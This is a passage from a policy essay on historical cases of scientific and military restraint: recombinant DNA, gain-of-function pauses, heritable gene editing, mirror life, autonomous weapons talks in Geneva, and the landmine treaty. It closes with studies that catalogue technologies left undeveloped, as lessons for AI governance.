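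Szilard had made a similar request in 1939, when he asked physicists to keep their results secret, but it failed because one laboratory in Paris refused. Berg's group had the standing that Szilard lacked, and it asked only for a short delay to a few experiments. But it had no influence over the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which was starting to use genetic engineering in the same years.

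About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Watson had changed his mind and wanted to end the halt without new rules. The British biologist Sydney Brenner pressed for a compromise in which scientists would use bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. Lawyers then warned the scientists that they might be liable if someone was hurt. On the last morning nearly everyone voted to resume most of the experiments, with stricter precautions for those they thought more dangerous, but still ruled out a few, such as copying genes from the most dangerous microbes. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda.

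NIH turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They bound only institutions that took NIH money, though companies generally followed them too. Some people outside science thought biologists should not set their own rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. Congress considered several bills to regulate the work but passed none. Biologists had gathered evidence that the weakened bacteria were very unlikely to cause disease, and NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from 1979. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making them voluntary. NIH kept them mandatory, but by then most experiments no longer needed its approval.

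None of the biologists behind the letter tried to make the halt permanent. They wanted to do the experiments, which they expected to explain how genes work and lead to new medicines. They also considered the dangers speculative, thought careful research could test whether they were real, and could tighten or loosen precautions for each experiment. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The moratorium achieved its purpose, but it provides little evidence that scientists would permanently give up work they value.

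### Funding pauses on dangerous virus research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Critics thought the knowledge was not worth the risk that an accident would start a pandemic. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers promised to stop such work for 60 days, and they extended the pause to about a year while governments wrote rules. After the work resumed, the two sides still disagreed about whether it was useful enough to justify any risk.

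The US government then imposed a pause of its own. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had a series of accidents, one of which may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants for such experiments, often called "gain-of-function" research, to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects at first, but NIH later exempted ten of them, in some cases because they might help develop treatments for MERS.

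The pause did not cover other pathogens or work that governments and companies paid for without American money. Whether it covered an experiment also depended on the expected results, which left the judgement largely to people who wanted the work to continue. EcoHealth Alliance, an American research group, was passing NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology to study bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether its planned experiments fell under the pause. They accepted the group's argument that the altered viruses were unlikely to be more dangerous, on condition that it report any that grew much faster than the original. In 2021 NIH disclosed that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and said the group had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH added that the viruses were too different from the one behind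 Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. In its place, the health department would weigh the risks and benefits of proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before NIH funded them. The department soon approved new work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. By early 2023 it had reviewed only three projects, and a federal advisory board recommended reviewing a wider range of research. The government adopted a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect in May 2025.

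President Trump halted that change the day before it was due. In an executive order of 5 May 2025, he told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. He also suspended such research elsewhere until the White House had written a new policy, and asked for a plan to govern work done without federal money. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis that many researchers did not consider dangerous. The new policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in early September 2025 without one.

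A funder can halt work quickly because it needs no treaty or new law. American officials have now stopped this research, restarted it and stopped it again, but each pause covered only research they funded, and they still haven't settled what counts as too dangerous.

### Heritable gene editing and He Jiankui

Most gene editing in medicine changes cells in one patient's body. Heritable editing changes an egg, sperm or embryo, so the child's descendants can inherit the change. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool that arrived in 2012, made heritable editing a practical possibility. In October 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should edit the human genome only for medical reasons and "without enacting modifications for descendants", as UN News (2015) reported. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington, backed by the American, British and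 Chinese scientific academies, declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. The organisers left scientists free to edit embryos in the laboratory.

This moratorium had conditions but no end date, and nobody was responsible for deciding when society had agreed. Dozens of countries go further and forbid heritable editing, and since late 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications for it.

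In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene that the virus exploits. There was little medical case for this, because doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his children. A third gene-edited child was born the following year. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethics documents and practised medicine illegally, and sentenced him to three years in prison. China's existing guidelines had forbidden the experiment without setting a clear penalty. The government has since made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime, which BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* describes as a retrospective justification for jailing him.

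Several American scientists had known of He's plans. Some advised him to stop, but none raised the alarm publicly. Joy's proposal had relied on scientists to report violations even when doing so would harm them, but these scientists did not speak out even though it would have done them little harm.

He Jiankui's experiment broke the restraint but did not end it. The restraint failed in 2018 if its purpose was to prevent the birth of any gene-edited child, but it did much better at keeping the practice from spreading. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment almost unanimously. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, did not get his government's approval. In the seven years after He's announcement, nobody else reported the birth of an edited child, although the experiment had shown that it could be done. A doctor might have done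 it secretly, but if it were true that someone will build a technology anyway, we would expect more than one known case.

Weak demand helps explain this. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose one without it, so few need editing. Barnett and colleagues argued that human cloning stayed rare because it gave nobody a quick advantage, and the same is probably true of gene editing. That explanation would be less reassuring if editing could safely give children traits that many parents want.

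He Jiankui's experiment persuaded some scientists that the 2015 statement had been too weak. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries wrote in *Nature* that every country should stop doctors from using heritable editing to make children (quoted in Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética's *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*). They proposed a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which any country could permit a particular use if it gave notice, consulted others and had public support. Berg signed the proposal, but Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, thought a formal moratorium was too rigid for such a fast-changing field. Governments did not adopt the proposal.

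In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. Their reasons were commercial as well as ethical, since a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in treatments for existing patients. Several start-ups were by then pursuing embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company whose backers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether it can be made safe. Manhattan Genomics originally called itself the Manhattan Project. Both companies said they would do years of research before attempting a pregnancy. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in countries where the law might allow it, such as the United Arab Emirates. National bans will be of limited use if one country with good clinics allows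 the work.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had long hoped to make such an organism, urged that nobody make one. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to fight off a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the scientists had been sceptical of the danger when they began to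 study it.

Scientists first raised the risk in 1992, but funders later paid for steps towards mirror cells. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to build them, and that Chinese and European funders supported related projects. The same year, according to Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to work on biological risks, including mirror life. Curiosity was a large part of the appeal of building mirror cells. "It's inherently incredibly cool," Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist and the warning's first author, told The New York Times (2024). Rotblat had heard curiosity given as the main reason for finishing the atomic bomb. The mirror-life researchers were curious too but stopped,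 though they had no war to win and at least ten years of work still ahead of them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the warning as a call for a moratorium. The warning is closer to a relinquishment, because it sets no date for starting again, although the scientists would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe. They want governments to ban research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and funders to refuse to pay for it. They would also block a few of the steps toward it, such as making a complete mirror genome. But they want no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which cannot copy themselves and might make longer-lasting drugs because the body is slow to break them down. Kurzweil had told Joy that he could accept restrictions this narrow.

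Safer bacteria allowed biologists to resume work after Asilomar. Adamala and colleagues reject that solution for mirror life because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, and anyone with a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium could remove its safeguards fairly easily. Others could also copy the method and leave the safeguards out.

### What scientists and funders have agreed

Soon after the 2024 warning, at a February 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two signatories of the 2024 warning wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror life had stopped, but that self-restraint would not be enough once the technology became feasible.

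Institutions have been slower to act. Several American funders have ruled out funding research aimed at mirror life, and in November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy published its reasons for refusing. Britain's public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to Ireland. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had put one in place. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland that he was disappointed and that he thought a rule against research aimed directly at mirror life was a simple request.

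The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers want governments to have a policy well before mirror life becomes feasible, according to United Nations University. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations on where to set limits. Its members include several Chinese scientists and Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiating team for New START. For now, restraint depends on the scientists' own promises and the decisions of separate funders.

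Some researchers may not have given up the goal of creating mirror life. Ireland (2026) wrote in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, published in July, that no research group was known to be trying to create mirror organisms. The same month, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research institute RAND, that some laboratories "have articulated the goal" of building a mirror cell. Both statements can be true, since a laboratory may have announced the goal and later dropped it.

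### Would someone build mirror life anyway?

The competition claim is unusually weak for mirror life. A country would gain nothing by getting a mirror bacterium before its rivals if the organism then spread through its own people and crops. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Commercial pressure is weak too. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition, because chemists could make enough of the useful molecules without living bacteria.

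Kalra and colleagues therefore advise the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. They would begin by working with China, and they warn that an agreement among American allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to avoid. They recognize that some people might still go ahead because they don't believe the warnings, think they could contain the organism, or mistake it for a weapon they could control. Open research and discussion could correct these mistakes about the danger, but would have no effect on an extremist group that wanted to cause as much harm as possible, a possibility also discussed in the Think Global Health essay.

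Such a group would probably need other people to do the hardest work first. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics laboratory, argues that the path to mirror bacteria "is not inevitable", because it would take large investments and at least a decade of technical progress. A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that legitimate laboratories should stop far enough short of creating mirror life that nobody else could finish the work. More had objected that relinquishment would restrain only those who agreed to it, but here that might be enough, because their research would otherwise make the work easy for everyone else.

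A wide gap of this kind would also rule out some useful research, and scientists disagree about how much to give up. The main dispute is over a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. It could make mirror drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also bring mirror life much closer. WHO notes that some scientists think nobody should make one. Fady would rather nobody did, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody ever put it into a living organism or a synthetic cell. At a Geneva meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to the science-diplomacy foundation that hosted it, argued for a few clear, narrow limits rather than a broad global framework. Narrow limits are easier to agree on, but they allow work that comes closer to causing a catastrophe.

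Some commentators think the alarm is excessive. The essay *Mirror Life* endorses the argument that biologists have repeatedly imagined disasters, from recombinant DNA onwards, that never happened, while the research brought benefits. That is a fair description of recombinant DNA. But past experiments that proved harmless reveal little about an organism that would differ from all known life, and the 2024 warning does not oppose most of the beneficial research. A better reason for doubt is that some of the evidence is still thin. Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but Ireland reports less certainty that the bacteria would escape immune defences. Fady's centre has proposed experiments to find out, none of which would bring scientists closer to creating mirror life.

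Monitoring for mirror organisms would not help enforce a ban the way seismometers do for nuclear tests, because it might find them too late. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now have a way to detect them, which could help people respond to an outbreak. But Kalra and colleagues warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Inspectors would therefore have to look for preparations. Adamala and colleagues suggest tracking sales of the mirror-image building blocks of DNA, which few laboratories have a reason to buy.

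### How the halts compare

The recombinant DNA pause ended as its organisers had planned, partly because they had asked a question that one meeting of experts could answer. The organisers of the 2015 summit asked for broad agreement in society before anyone used heritable gene editing, which no meeting can declare. Their moratorium has therefore lasted for more than a decade without becoming either a permanent ban or a set of rules for going ahead. The first American funding pause on virus research was replaced by rules, but these satisfied so few critics that a later government stopped the work again.

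The restraint on mirror life has held for two years, but nobody could have broken it yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still puts the technology ten to 30 years away. Some scientists have given up the ambition of creating it, but no company has had to withdraw a product and no army has had to destroy a weapon. The promises are therefore easy to keep, and this is a good time to pass laws, before anyone has an investment to defend. Heritable editing attracted serious investors only years after scientists had called its use irresponsible, and mirror biology could follow the same course if someone found a profitable use for it.

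The restraint on mirror life would also have to be much stricter than the one on human gene editing, which one ambitious scientist was able to break. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children and their families, and governments had time to punish him and tighten their laws. If Adamala and colleagues are right about the danger, the first mirror bacterium to escape could do irreversible harm.

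## Autonomous weapons: negotiating limits on robots while armies build them

When biologists agreed not to make mirror bacteria, nobody was yet able to make them. By contrast, several armies already had simple autonomous weapons when governments began discussing limits on them in 2014. The weapons have spread during the talks. In November 2026 governments agreed to start drafting international rules but did not settle whether the rules would be binding.

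An autonomous weapon picks its own targets. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if someone decides beforehand what sort of object it should attack. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it, fits this description. A drone that a pilot steers by video and a missile that follows a tank a soldier has chosen do not. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), is much the same.

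### Why only armed robots

Joy wanted to give up dangerous robotics mainly because he feared robots that could copy themselves. Since then, nobody prominent appears to have proposed a general halt to civilian robotics, only limits on particular uses. The British anthropologist Kathleen Richardson launched a campaign against sex robots in 2015, San Francisco restricted delivery robots on its pavements in 2017, and American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 partly to keep fully automated machinery out of ports. Their concerns were dignity, crowded pavements and jobs, and none of them wanted to stop robotics research. Civilian robots do useful work, and regulators can deal with a harmful one after it appears, so there has been little reason to propose a broader halt.

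Armed robots are the part of robotics that people have tried to give up. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked every country to declare a moratorium on testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until governments had agreed on rules. No major military power did so. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to arm them, but arms manufacturers made no such promise. The six companies' promise was a real relinquishment, though they gave up little business because most of their customers were civilians.

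### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before members set up the formal expert group.

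The group's instructions expanded slowly. In December 2021 members told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). Delegates therefore spent three years drafting the contents of an agreement without knowing whether it would be a treaty.

The December 2025 draft would forbid the use of only those autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law (the laws of war), including those whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commanders would restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and would ensure that the weapon could not significantly change its own mission. An army could comply with all of this and still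 build autonomous weapons. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a broader ban, covering autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

The United States and Russia weakened even the narrow version. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), they and other countries removed references to ethics, predictability, reliability, design and development from the final report, which the group adopted in September 2026. Losing the references to design and development matters most for relinquishment, because a limit on use alone leaves everyone free to build the weapons. The report still states that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. In an earlier round,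 the United States and Russia had objected to treating human control as a critical issue at all, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*.

American officials argue that existing law governs these weapons and that voluntary guidelines are enough. Russia and Israel also consider the law sufficient, and Turkey told the group that its work should not become the basis for a binding agreement, according to a United Nations transcript. Supporters of a treaty, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, reply that the laws of war were written for human decisions. A commander who sends out a weapon that behaves unpredictably may not have intended the deaths it causes, and the weapon itself can't be tried. The American position is partly right, because the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any means. But the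 law doesn't specify how much control a person must keep, so each army decides that for itself.

Support for a treaty has grown quickly. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate at the September 2025 session. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the CCW's membership. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots says that 130 countries support a binding agreement in principle and that only about a dozen oppose one. The opponents include several of the countries most able to build the weapons.

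### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's members met from 16 November to decide what should follow. The Swiss chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding agreement, while Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave open whether an agreement would be binding, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

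Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters of a treaty made concessions. Early in the week, a clear majority had backed the chair's proposal. By the last night, the "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed.

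Members agreed instead that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and they will decide afterwards whether it is binding. They had also used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, but the group is now supposed to draft an agreement rather than collect possible measures. Switzerland called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the drafters should work out which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

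The Red Cross has the better case. The United States and Russia can still veto a binding text in 2028, and the November decision gives them no new reason to refrain. Løvold concludes that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW.

### What armies did in the meantime

In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that their operators had programmed them to attack without a data link. Nobody has established whether a drone chose and killed anyone by itself. Inspectors checking compliance with a ban could not tell by looking whether a drone or its pilot picks the targets, since the difference may lie only in the software.

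The war in Ukraine gave both sides a practical reason to automate. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, and jamming often cuts the signal in the last stretch before the target. Engineers therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A person still selects the target, so these drones do not meet the UN definition of an autonomous weapon, but a drone that can recognise a vehicle well enough to follow it already has much of what it needs to find one. Armies have also used semi-autonomous weapons in Sudan and the Middle East. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told Reuters that the media had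 reported early use of fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

American policy does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often assume it does. Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive also requires senior officials to give certain autonomous weapons an extra review and engineers to retest a weapon if machine learning changes how it operates (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

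It is hard to know how much the review restrains anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no weapon had met the criteria, or officials had used their power to waive the review for urgent military need. The Pentagon has since said little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress has passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

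In 2026 American policy moved towards faster adoption. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a hasty revision might endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the revision cut testing short. Earlier in the year the AI company Anthropic had refused to drop its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

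The Senate armed services committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write the human judgment rule into law, require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. In the same draft, the committee urges the military to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. It would be the country's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo the next day ordered the Army to set up a similar command (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Under a memo of 30 November, the joint command aims to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare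 Command*). A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. Much of the command's equipment will be drones that people steer, but it should be operating more than a year before the Geneva group is due to finish its draft.

### Blinding lasers, banned in time

CCW members have banned a new weapon before, when they adopted a protocol in October 1995 against lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had used such lasers on any scale, but armies were close to doing so. A Chinese company was advertising one that year, and the US Army had developed another that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Pentagon cancelled the Army's laser the same month the protocol was adopted. More than 100 countries have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, and there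 is no sign that any army has since made blinding lasers a regular weapon.

The ban on blinding lasers was easy because it took little away from armies. The protocol still allowed the lasers they relied on to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damaged eyes by accident. It also permits lasers that dazzle temporarily. Soldiers already had many ways to stop an enemy, so blinding him added little. Blinding lasers would have been cheap to copy, and generals could imagine their own troops and pilots as victims. Blindness also horrified the public in a way that other wounds did not. No soldiers had come to depend on the weapon, so nobody had to persuade an army at war to give up something that worked.

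Autonomous weapons shared some of these features in 2013. Few armies relied on them, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would still have allowed missile defences. But governments already expected autonomy to be useful in many kinds of weapon, which they never expected of blinding. Starting negotiations earlier might have helped, but a ban would still have been harder to agree on than the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

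### The landmine treaty and the countries that left

Landmines are a better comparison, because armies had used them for decades when governments banned them. An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches it, which can happen long after a war has ended. In 1996 the CCW's members failed to agree on a ban and settled for restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, so that opponents could not veto a ban, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Some campaigners now want to take the same route for autonomous weapons.

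The treaty achieved a great deal even though major military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, never joined. More than 160 countries did join, and they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia laid mines there on a vast scale.

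Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had said that the threat to countries next to Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their soldiers needed every available means of defending the border. Mines slow an advancing army and force it into places where defenders can fire on it, which appeals to a small country with a long border. Finland, whose border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long, had destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012. Officials in Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since spoken of producing mines at home.

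Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay in the mine-ban treaty, arguing that departures would weaken the stigma that had made mines rarer. So the threat from Russia did not force every neighbour to leave. But Norway gave up less by staying than Finland would have, because its border with Russia is much shorter and lies in the far north.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. A member has to give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, and other members objected that the treaty does not allow this. The withdrawal rule was meant to stop countries from abandoning the ban when they would most want to use mines, but it also gives a country that expects an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. The five neighbours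 left while the treaty still allowed it, whether or not this rule influenced their decisions.

### Giving up a weapon that works

The landmine treaty shows that countries can give up a weapon after it has proved useful. For two decades its members went without mines while Russia and others were free to keep them, which a strict version of the competition claim would not predict. But most members did not expect to need mines soon. When Russia's invasion changed that expectation, five of the members for whom the ban was most demanding left the treaty. Restraint among countries that felt safe still saved many civilians from mines, but it doesn't show that the same countries will hold back once they feel threatened.

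A promise from Russia to give up mines might not have kept the five countries in the treaty either. Finland wants mines to stop soldiers and vehicles, which they would do whether or not Russia had any. Similarly, drones that resist jamming are useful to Ukraine whether or not Russia has them. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players are better off if both cooperate, but Ukraine faces a larger army and might be worse off if both sides gave up autonomous drones, even if each could verify that the other had done so.

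The best remaining chance of limiting autonomous weapons is therefore a limit that leaves armies a reasonable alternative. A ban on weapons that select people as targets would still allow defences against missiles and drones, and software that guides a weapon to a target a person has picked. Both sides in Ukraine also steer some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect, so a human pilot can stay in control, although the drones have a shorter range. These alternatives become less convincing as battles speed up and one person has to supervise more drones, which is a reason to settle the limit soon.

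Letting members leave a treaty has drawbacks, but so does forbidding it. Some governments would never have signed the mine ban without an exit. The five that left announced their decision, debated it in parliament and gave six months' notice, whereas the Soviet Union stayed in the biological weapons treaty and cheated. When a country leaves openly, the other members at least know that it is no longer bound. Six months may be enough notice for mines, which mainly threaten the people who cross a particular piece of ground. Anyone drafting an exit clause for an AI agreement has to consider that the same period could be far too short for a technology whose owner might gain a decisive lead in that time.

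## What separated restraints that lasted from those that broke

The landmine treaty went 28 years before any member left, while the first pause in nuclear testing broke down in under three. Explaining such differences requires more than a few famous cases, and since 2022 researchers interested in AI have been collecting others in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology.

### Lists of technologies that people left alone

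Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has listed, by his count, about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which need much more investigation. He included restraints that one actor chose alone, that several actors agreed on, or that outsiders imposed. He also used his own judgement to rate how strong each restraint was and how relevant it is to advanced AI.

Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes several cases in which nobody decided to hold back. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and the English neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases were deliberate. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust",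 a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than people at the time often expected. He doesn't think this makes restraint on AI likely. Unlike AI, several of the abandoned technologies either needed long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them.

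Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a shorter list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She guessed that the technologies on it were valuable, and concerns about safety or ethics seemed to be making them advance or spread far more slowly than they could. They include nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace also pointed out that valuable technologies can stall even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She inferred that economic forces are weaker than people usually assume.

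AI Impacts then looked for cases that met a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes a general who gives up a weapon because it doesn't work. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier work, and chose promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that they had investigated by late 2023: nuclear power in some countries, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example with particles that reflect sunlight) and vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers.

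Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew several lessons from these three cases. Social norms can hold back even a very valuable technology, especially when regulators can enforce them. Scientists have the most influence early on. Geoengineering was nearly taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. Restricting the use of a technology also slows its improvement. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition cut construction from about 1970, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn.

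### Unattractive technologies and forgotten successes

The main doubt about the three AI Impacts cases is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could collect most of that value. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which plant owners can't charge for. Korzekwa therefore can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture.

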